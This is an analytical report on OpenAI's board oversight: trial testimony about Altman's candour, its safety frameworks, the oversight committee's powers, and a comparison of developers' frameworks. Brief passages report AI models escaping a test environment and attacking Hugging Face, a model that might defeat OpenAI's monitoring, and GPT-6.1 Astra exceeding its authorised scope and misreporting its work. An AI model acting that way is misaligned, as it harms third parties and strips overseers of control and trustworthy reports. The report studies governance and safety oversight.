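Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and testified for Musk's side, did not think the early GPT-4 model used in India was a large risk, but she worried about the precedent. A company that ignores the panel over a low-risk model may also ignore it over a dangerous one. A director who asked only whether the test had harmed anyone would have missed both the precedent and the fact that OpenAI's partner did not feel bound by the panel.

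Although Campbell criticized OpenAI, she also said that xAI, Musk's company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI's, according to an article reposted by SarkariForms.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner gave her first long account of the launch in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the interview, and OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Two years later, Toner told the jury the same thing under oath. *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that she presented it as one example of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, and said she was used to the board not being informed about things.

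Shivon Zilis, another former director, supports Toner on the main point. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she had an obvious reason to favour his side. Toner had no such tie to Musk, but she had helped to dismiss Altman and had that decision to defend. Still, both were directors at the time and described what they themselves had or had not heard, which makes their evidence better than most of the testimony about Altman's honesty.

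In this testimony, "the board" must mean mainly the outside directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and as senior executives they presumably knew the company was about to launch a chatbot. Any of them could have told the outside directors. Boumosleh and Reeb suggested that putting more managers on a board weakens the chief executive's control over information, but OpenAI's board had two managers besides Altman, and the outside directors still heard about the launch from social media.

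OpenAI's defence is that there was little to report. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months. Toner's complaint does not depend on the model being dangerous, and nobody in this testimony alleges that ChatGPT had failed a safety test.

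Taylor and Summers's answer is somewhat persuasive if boards need to hear only about new models. Outside developers could already use the underlying model, and few people expected the chatbot to become so popular. But a free chatbot open to anyone brings a model to a far larger public, including people with no technical knowledge and some who mean harm. Staff could have sent the directors a short note saying that the company was giving the public a new way to use an old model. Writing it would have taken almost no effort, so failing to send one is harder to excuse than a delay in reporting a complicated test result.

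### The contested GPT-4 features

In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner asked for the documents and found that the DSB had approved only one.

The panel members and anyone who had read the papers knew what the panel had approved. Any of them could have corrected Altman if they had known what he told the directors, but staff who aren't at a board meeting may not find out what was said there. The directors would not have thought anything was missing, because they had received a clear answer to the question that mattered.

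In the other three episodes, directors found out from someone else or too late to act. Toner could check Altman's statement herself because the panel had kept a record and the statement was specific enough to compare with it. If he had told the board that "the safety work is going well", she could not have disproved it with any document. She also had the background to see why the approvals mattered. Any director had the legal right to see such records, but a director who trusts the chief executive has no reason to ask for them.

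The evidence for this episode is the weakest of the four. It comes from a press summary of a book excerpt that relies on insiders. It also doesn't establish that Altman lied, because he might have misunderstood the status of the approvals or expected the other two to come through shortly. Whatever the reason, the directors were wrongly reassured, and if Toner had not checked, they would have believed that the panel had approved two features that it had not.

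Altman defended his character in general terms, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Musk's lawyers cross-examined him on the testimony of Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

### GPT-4 Turbo

Before a model launch in 2023, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the DSB did not need to review the model. Murati testified that this was not the department's view. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, Jason Kwon led the department at the time, and The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023.

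McCauley named GPT-4 Turbo in her deposition and also said that Altman had been dishonest about the legal advice. The article that SarkariForms reposted says she placed the launch in India. This seems to confuse two episodes, because Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India the year before. Her testimony adds less than it seems to, because she was an outside director who had probably learned of the exchange from others, whereas Murati was describing what Altman had said to her.

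Altman and Murati knew, and so did Kwon's legal department once Murati had checked with it. Murati was well placed to tell the board because she ran the technical side of the company and had heard the statement herself. The legal department could have confirmed to the directors what it had advised. A written opinion from the lawyers, sent to both the panel and Altman, would have prevented any dispute about what they had said.

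Murati's evidence, if true, shows that Altman misreported the legal advice to her. It doesn't by itself show that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, because an executive who learns that a review is required can still arrange one. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further and claimed that Altman had released the model without any safety review.

Staff could reasonably disagree about whether a cheaper version of an approved model should go back to the panel, and asking the lawyers what the agreement with Microsoft required would have been a sensible way to settle the question. This uncertainty makes Altman's alleged statement more serious, because people who were unsure would have relied on it.

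It is less certain how the directors learned of the exchange. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports Toner's testimony that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documentation behind the decision to dismiss Altman, and the directors most likely learned of the exchange through that documentation. If so, they heard about a release decision from two executives who had stopped trusting Altman, as part of a case for removing him.

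### The firing and the WilmerHale review

The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and announced that he had not been consistently candid with it. The four directors who made the decision were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. McCauley testified that they had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior managers. She said the board had come to doubt that it could trust what Altman told it.

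Some of those concerns were unrelated to models. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. Toner said on the podcast in 2024 that after she co-wrote a paper more favourable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him by then.

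Much of the directors' written evidence came from inside the management team. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo after they asked him for screenshots. He also acknowledged that he knew some of what it described only secondhand. As a director, he was entitled to raise these matters with the rest of the board. But the memo was a private case against one person, and the directors apparently did not ask Altman to respond to it before they acted. Regular reports from the DSB would have given them the facts about each release sooner and left them with less need to decide which executive to believe.

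Murati testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. But she also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had removed him. She became interim chief executive, and privately supported the board's decision while also being in touch with Altman about his return. She told the court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her behaviour may have been inconsistent, or she may have thought the complaints were true and feared that dismissing him would destroy the company.

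More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and the board reinstated Altman within days. McCauley and Toner resigned. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. OpenAI did not create its Safety and Security Committee until 2024. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also testified at the trial.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board had hired. WilmerHale concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. It also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

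OpenAI and its defenders have used this finding to argue that safety was not the issue. Toner partly agrees, as she has also denied that a frightening technical advance prompted the dismissal. The finding is compatible with the testimony in this section, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misinforms them about safety reviews even if they don't believe any particular product is dangerous. The published summary doesn't cover the four episodes or the accuracy of Altman's statements to the board, so it neither confirms nor refutes the witnesses' accounts.

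### David Schizer's evidence on nonprofit custom

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on how nonprofits are normally governed. He had spent three years as chief executive of a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. He told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that directors may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

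Molo then asked Schizer to assume, among other things, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept this conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also thought it unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information.

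Schizer's answers depended on facts that he had not investigated and the jury never decided, so they are not evidence that Altman did any of this. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he estimated he had received $300,000 to $375,000 so far. He had never testified as an expert before. Experts usually charge for their time and lawyers routinely give them facts to assume, but lawyers also choose experts whose opinions will help their client.

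The defence lawyer Randall Jackson attacked Schizer's expertise, saying he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand the technology to say what a nonprofit board is responsible for. He was right on that narrow point, since directors can object to a false statement about whether a model has been reviewed without understanding how the model works. Knowing the technology would matter more if directors had to judge whether the review was any good, or whether a new version of a model was different enough to need another review.

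Jackson's main argument concerned the nonprofit's stake in the commercial company, which was worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more if the board had done its job, which fits his criticism of the nonprofit's deals with Microsoft. The value of the stake has no bearing on whether directors received accurate reports about models.

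Schizer's standard of "complete and reliable" information goes further than the Delaware duties described earlier, which prohibit bad faith and require candour mainly when directors are making a decision. If the witnesses are right, his standard would cover all four episodes, including the launch of ChatGPT, where the directors had no decision to make.

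## What developers' published safety rules promise the board

Since the disputes of 2022 and 2023, OpenAI has published rules for its safety reviews that give directors a role. It issued the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025 and added the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The two documents show how a test result moves up from the evaluators and where the duty to pass it on ends.

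### From an evaluation to a release decision

The *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. Models at the High threshold need adequate safeguards before release. Those at the Critical threshold also need them during development, even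 if OpenAI never plans to release them.

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. They first run automated tests and compare the results with a score that staff chose in advance as a sign of possible danger. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts.

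If the model has crossed the threshold, the SAG reviews a second document, the Safeguards Report, which describes how the deployment could lead to severe harm, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The report should also list any notable limitations in the information. The SAG can then recommend release, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower deployment.

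The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. It also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who decides any question the group needs settled. Leadership can decide without the SAG, because OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The SAG must give reasons for its recommendation, but the framework has no provision for reporting a minority view.

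The SAG, a staff panel, makes the final decision on the narrower question of whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. That is an improvement on the GPT-4 Turbo episode, in which executives disagreed about what the lawyers had said. There should also be a record of the SAG's decision, because OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports the group receives and its reasoning.

### What the directors receive

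OpenAI describes the directors' role, which comes at the end of this process, in a short paragraph of an appendix. It says the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "will be given visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports and information from leadership as its oversight role demands. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary".

These are substantial powers, but directors have to know when to use them, as with the legal right to inspect records. The framework does not require anyone to send the committee the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report or the SAG's recommendation, and it sets no deadline for telling directors about a decision. Management could provide "visibility into processes" by explaining how testing works, without showing directors the results for any particular model.

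A result just below a threshold is especially easy for directors to miss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. If directors then see only a list of models that crossed a threshold, they won't learn how close this one came or how much the evaluators doubted their own test.

A separate OpenAI commitment partly fills the gap. When OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee, it said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) again described the committee's task as overseeing major releases. Such a briefing is closer to what a director needs because it covers actual results and doesn't depend on a request. However, "major" may exclude an upgrade or a tool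 that only staff use, and the briefing comes from the same leadership that makes the release decision.

The rules also leave open whether directors hear before or after that decision. A power to reverse a decision applies only once someone has made it. In practice, the committee seems to review at least some models beforehand. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee's requests for more data "prior to final review" had sometimes delayed a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. This practice is better than the published rule, but OpenAI could abandon it without changing the framework.

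OpenAI may have more precise rules that it has not published. Not For Private Gain has asked it to publish the nonprofit board's written resolution on the scope of the committee's authority. The group also points out that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release. The *Preparedness Framework*, which is older than those agreements, lets "the Board" reverse decisions, but OpenAI's nonprofit and its commercial arm now have separate boards with mostly the same members.

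Several other kinds of information can reach management without reaching the committee. If a severe risk develops quickly, the SAG can process a report urgently, and its chair should coordinate with leadership. OpenAI's security teams also send leadership the results of internal and external assessments. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate them and correct the ones it substantiates. The framework doesn't require anyone to notify the committee in any of these cases, even though a board would want to hear about an urgent risk, a failed security assessment or a proven breach.

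OpenAI's leadership can also relax the safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. The company must rigorously confirm that the competitor has done so, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Leadership does not have to ask the board first, so directors could learn from a public announcement that their company had lowered its standards, much as their predecessors learned about ChatGPT.

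Any OpenAI employee may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. OpenAI also publishes the scope and results of its testing and its reasons for major deployments, sometimes with redactions. Directors can read that account, but the model is usually public by then.

### The 2026 framework

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The table shows what happens to a test result under both frameworks.

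| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, and some agents that only staff use | Mainly models in external use; in some cases internal ones, for the risk that they evade oversight |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
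| Who assesses the result | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI, sometimes with outside experts |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Refers to the Preparedness Framework |
| Written report | Capabilities Report and, where needed, Safeguards Report | Safety and Security Model Report |
| What directors receive | "Visibility into processes", and reports they require | Material changes to the framework |
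| Before or after the decision | Not specified | Not specified |
| Whether the board can reverse it | Yes, "where necessary" | Refers to the Preparedness Framework |

The 2026 document does contain one firm duty to inform directors. Staff must present material changes in the framework to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, and OpenAI must publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The presentation is "for oversight", so directors don't have to approve the changes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, the SAG reviews changes and leadership decides on them. The 2026 document doesn't guarantee that directors will also hear about a worrying assessment of a model.

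The Model Report would be useful to a board. In it, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. A director with this list could ask every few months whether any of the conditions had arisen. But the framework doesn't name the SSC or the Irish directors as recipients of the report, although the Irish board has to oversee the same risks. The rules on safety incidents don't mention directors either. They provide for alerts to "appropriate internal teams" and for reports to the authorities where the law requires them.

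Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. It notes that the newer text lacks the rule on halting development at the Critical threshold, covers less internal use, and no longer makes the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also notes that the older document promised to work with outside testers, while the newer one says OpenAI "may" seek their input.

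The complaint about internal use is the strongest of these. The one about outside testing is weaker, because the 2025 promise applies only if OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing and a suitable tester is available. The newer document is broader in some respects. Its threshold for harm is far lower, and it covers harmful manipulation, which the *Preparedness Framework* leaves to other policies. It also treats loss of control as a separate category, though OpenAI describes much of its work on manipulation and loss of control as exploratory.

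Not For Private Gain's larger concern is that managers may come to treat OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as binding and its *Preparedness Framework* as optional, because OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks the first. A board could guard against this by asking for a report on compliance with both.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The *Preparedness Framework* had no standard for safeguards on Critical models when OpenAI published it, because OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the document before it had one. Until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, the rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development".

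On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and called Astra the first model to receive it. Not For Private Gain observed that month that OpenAI's framework was 17 months old and still had no Critical standard. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year. OpenAI may have reviewed it and decided to change nothing, but that would be hard to defend with a Critical model approaching.

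OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described stronger isolation for risky workloads and new limits on their internet access. OpenAI had not previously monitored all runs in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that used tools and involved a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. A significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until they met the new standard.

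Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising its Critical safeguards at the moment of need, even if one could argue that the company had now specified them in a blog post instead of the framework. The objection is especially strong for directors, because they can check whether a model meets a standard written in advance. If managers write the standard while the model is waiting for release, directors have to judge both together, mostly on the word of people who want to proceed.

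The August post also contains the 30-minute rules for alerting staff and pausing suspicious activity, but it doesn't mention the SSC or the board. OpenAI could require staff to tell the committee within a day or two about every pause that turned out to be justified.

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to bring the new safeguards together. On 28 September it was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training, and said it aspired to full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. It continued to apply the Critical rating in the meantime. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that the company had released another model with that rating to a small group of vetted customers.

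### The dispute over the preparedness team

The information directors receive also depends on who writes the reports to the SAG. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, assigned a Preparedness team to research, evaluate, monitor and forecast severe risks, and to combine the results in regular reports to the SAG. The 2025 version describes the reports in more detail but does not assign them to a particular team.

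In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper reported that OpenAI had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

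OpenAI denied the report, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The Next Web had published Constantin's article without first asking OpenAI for comment. A spokesperson later told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

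In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still oversees or includes these people. Constantin wrote that no single team now had a full view of the risks, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has one.

Some dangers cross the boundaries between subjects. The *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model with High cyber capability that could also act independently for long periods might defeat OpenAI's monitoring, which would weaken the company's control of every other risk. Specialists who each look at one area could find nothing alarming in theirs, so someone has to combine their results and report the combined assessment upward. The published rules give that person, whether Jain or the head of a separate team, no direct way to report to the SSC, so the committee would hear the assessment through leadership.

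### Internal use, limited releases and partners' tests

OpenAI's rules are most complete when the company is about to release a new frontier model to the public. For earlier or less conventional steps, the process for reporting test results to the board may never begin.

The *Preparedness Framework* only partly covers internal use. It applies to an agent used only by staff if the agent is significant and substantially more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI can also select a checkpoint for assessment during development if it expects a severe risk before release. A model with High cyber capability must have safeguards against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale" internal deployment, but the framework doesn't define large-scale. For a model that reaches High in AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only stronger security. This is surprisingly light, because a model that can act as a research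 engineer does its most consequential work inside the company. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers even less internal use, as the table shows.

Neither document has a separate procedure for limited releases. A trial with a few thousand users could count as a new deployment under the *Preparedness Framework*, but directors have no special right to be told when it begins. The framework treats restricted access as a possible safeguard. OpenAI can argue that a dangerous model is safe enough because only trusted customers can use it, and can widen access in steps while watching for abuse. This is reasonable for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, which is meant for security professionals. But the SAG may then see a limited release mainly as evidence of caution, whereas a director would also want to know who the users are and what they have done with the model.

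Tests by partners are the largest omission. The *Preparedness Framework* has no rule for a company, such as Microsoft, that has a copy of an OpenAI model and tests it on its own customers. Nobody at OpenAI has a stated duty to tell the SAG or the SSC if a partner ignores the company's advice. If Microsoft repeated its test of GPT-4 in India today, the published rules would give the directors no more assurance of hearing about it than they had in 2022.

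ChatGPT would probably escape review as well. OpenAI must reassess an existing model when a significant change in deployment makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". But a model with no plausible chance of reaching a High threshold falls outside the framework, however many people use it. GPT-3.5 was weak by current standards, so a free chatbot built on it would give the SAG little to review. Toner complained that directors learned of the launch on Twitter. The launch was a very important decision for the company, but a framework limited to catastrophic risk doesn't cover it.

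### How twelve developers compare

Other developers leave gaps too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve developers. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies on risk management, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each score, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

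Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

The median score for governance, which includes decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight, was 20 percent, while a company that copied the best practices would reach 75 percent. This was the widest gap in the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from established practice elsewhere, whereas parts of risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that don't exist yet. If they are right, developers have little excuse for vague rules on board reporting, because specifying which reports directors receive and when doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

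Two of the detailed results concern where directors get their facts. The first is about having a senior executive specifically responsible for risk, whom the board could question in addition to the chief executive. Anthropic scored 75 percent for documenting such a position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role without describing it fully. The median score was zero. A risk officer who reports only to the chief executive would be less useful to directors, so a high score doesn't prove that the board has an independent source.

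Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, the staff who check whether a company follows its own rules. Without such a check, a board that asks whether managers followed the safety framework may get its answer from the managers.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and often leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework does name the decision-maker, but its provisions for the board are similarly vague. The committee requires information "as necessary" and the board reverses decisions "where necessary", without criteria for when either is necessary.

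The study has limits, which the researchers acknowledge. Scoring involves judgment, and a company gets credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality. The scores are also based on documents, which may differ from what companies do. A developer that gives its directors thorough confidential briefings would get no credit for them unless its framework mentioned them, and another could score well for a board clause that nobody uses. The benchmark comes largely from earlier work by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, so companies that prefer another approach to risk management might reasonably dispute some criteria.

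The results describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and any later revision needs a new assessment. The researchers found that some developers had weakened their commitments or made them less specific over time without clearly justifying the change. They also found that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat when a company publishes no record of its changes. Directors, though, can ask management for a copy of the old text with the changes marked.

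## Reporting lines between a parent, its subsidiary and outside directors

A published framework is one source of directors' powers, but managers can usually revise it themselves. Board resolutions, company charters and agreements with public officials are harder to change. At OpenAI, these documents also have to link two boards, one at the OpenAI Foundation and one at OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation, the original nonprofit, controls the Group, whose staff build, test and sell the models. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. The directors with the clearest power to stop a release therefore sit at the Foundation, while nearly all the technical information is at the Group.

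### From advisory group to oversight committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with both directors and staff. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors were Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The staff members were OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

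Five technical leaders sat on the committee, so it could get answers without waiting for a report. But those leaders and Altman were reviewing work they were responsible for. The mixed membership also meant that the committee could not exercise the board's powers, because under the Delaware rule described earlier, only directors can sit on a committee that does so.

In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. The list no longer includes Altman, Taylor or the staff experts. The committee, together with the full board, gained authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

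After removing the experts, OpenAI promised the directors other sources of information. They would get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, reports on monitoring after release, and regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. These promises go further than the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published seven months later. Contact with the safety teams may be the most valuable, because it gives directors a source below senior management. Managers could still choose which representatives the directors meet, though.

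The same announcement contains an early example of directors receiving test results. The committee had reviewed the evaluations of OpenAI's o1 model and the criteria staff used to judge whether the model was fit to launch. OpenAI did not say whether the directors saw the results before the launch or how much detail they received.

OpenAI also said in 2024 that the committee would approve a new safety framework for model launches. That is hard to reconcile with the *Preparedness Framework*, under which leadership decides on changes. The committee may have approved the 2025 version privately, but the framework gives it no right to approve the next version.

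### What the committee may see, require and halt

OpenAI's restructuring gave two public officials leverage over these arrangements. In 2024 the company planned to end the nonprofit's control of its commercial business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also examined the plan. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes. OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit kept control, and made commitments in return for the two officials not objecting.

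The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, sets out the committee's position:

- It oversees and reviews the "safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the affiliates it controls, for both the development and the deployment of models.
- A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security.
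- It can require measures to reduce a risk.
- It can halt the release of a model or system, even where the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release.

Directors can halt a release over a near miss that the *Preparedness Framework* allows, but only if they hear about it. The agreement doesn't require anyone to send them the evaluators' reports, and it sets no deadline for telling them about a test.

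Directors should be better informed if they have an approval right, because they need the facts before they can agree to an action. But the right's scope is uncertain, because it has to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders don't know what that practice was. The committee's underlying authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has never explained publicly which decisions it counts as "safety and security". The committee might have to approve training runs and new internal uses, or only product launches. Bonta's office has a way to find out, because OpenAI must give it the contract and any material amendment, as well as advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

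The agreement also sets aside the PBC directors' usual balancing duty on safety and security. On those matters they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity. A director therefore can't defend a risky launch by citing investors' returns, but could still vote for it if they believed humanity would be better off with OpenAI staying ahead of less careful competitors.

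Kolter, as chair, cannot be a director of the PBC. Under the agreement, he can instead attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, including those of the Audit & Risk Committee that the PBC must set up. He receives all information that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about AI safety and security.

These rights let Kolter see what the PBC's board sees, so they don't help if managers keep a bad result from that board too. As a director of the Foundation, he has a legal right to inspect its records, but the test results are mostly in the PBC's files. He could also miss an occasional paper about a product launch like ChatGPT's if nobody classed it as a safety matter.

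A paragraph about resources gives the Foundation a stronger way to get information. The PBC must provide, free of charge, the staff, research, models and technical support that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this right to assign several evaluators to the committee full time, with access to every checkpoint. But the decision belongs to the Foundation's full board, most of whose members are also PBC directors.

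Disputes under the 2025 agreement go to a state court in San Francisco. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. ITPro quotes Bonta's claim that the company "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Whether or not the case relies on the agreement, it shows that the office that receives OpenAI's governance documents is willing to sue the company over safety.

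### The committee's record on releases

Kolter gave the best public evidence of how the committee uses its powers when he testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's questions and requests for data had also caused many other delays. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

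This was first-hand testimony under oath, although Kolter had some interest in showing that his own committee was effective. It establishes that information about some models reached directors early enough for them to delay a release. It doesn't reveal which models these were, what worried the directors or how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because managers may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may never have asked for a delay that would have cost the company much.

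GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September 2026 with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, would have been a harder test. InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, states that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. If so, the committee presumably cleared it, but the article doesn't report a vote. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, management decides, so the directors could instead have received a briefing and raised no objection. A formal vote would be better evidence that they had examined the model, because it would normally leave minutes and papers. At the time of the report, Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

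Later that month OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model trained to stay within its scope may also give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting, and someone at OpenAI had to decide whether that gain was worth the added risk.

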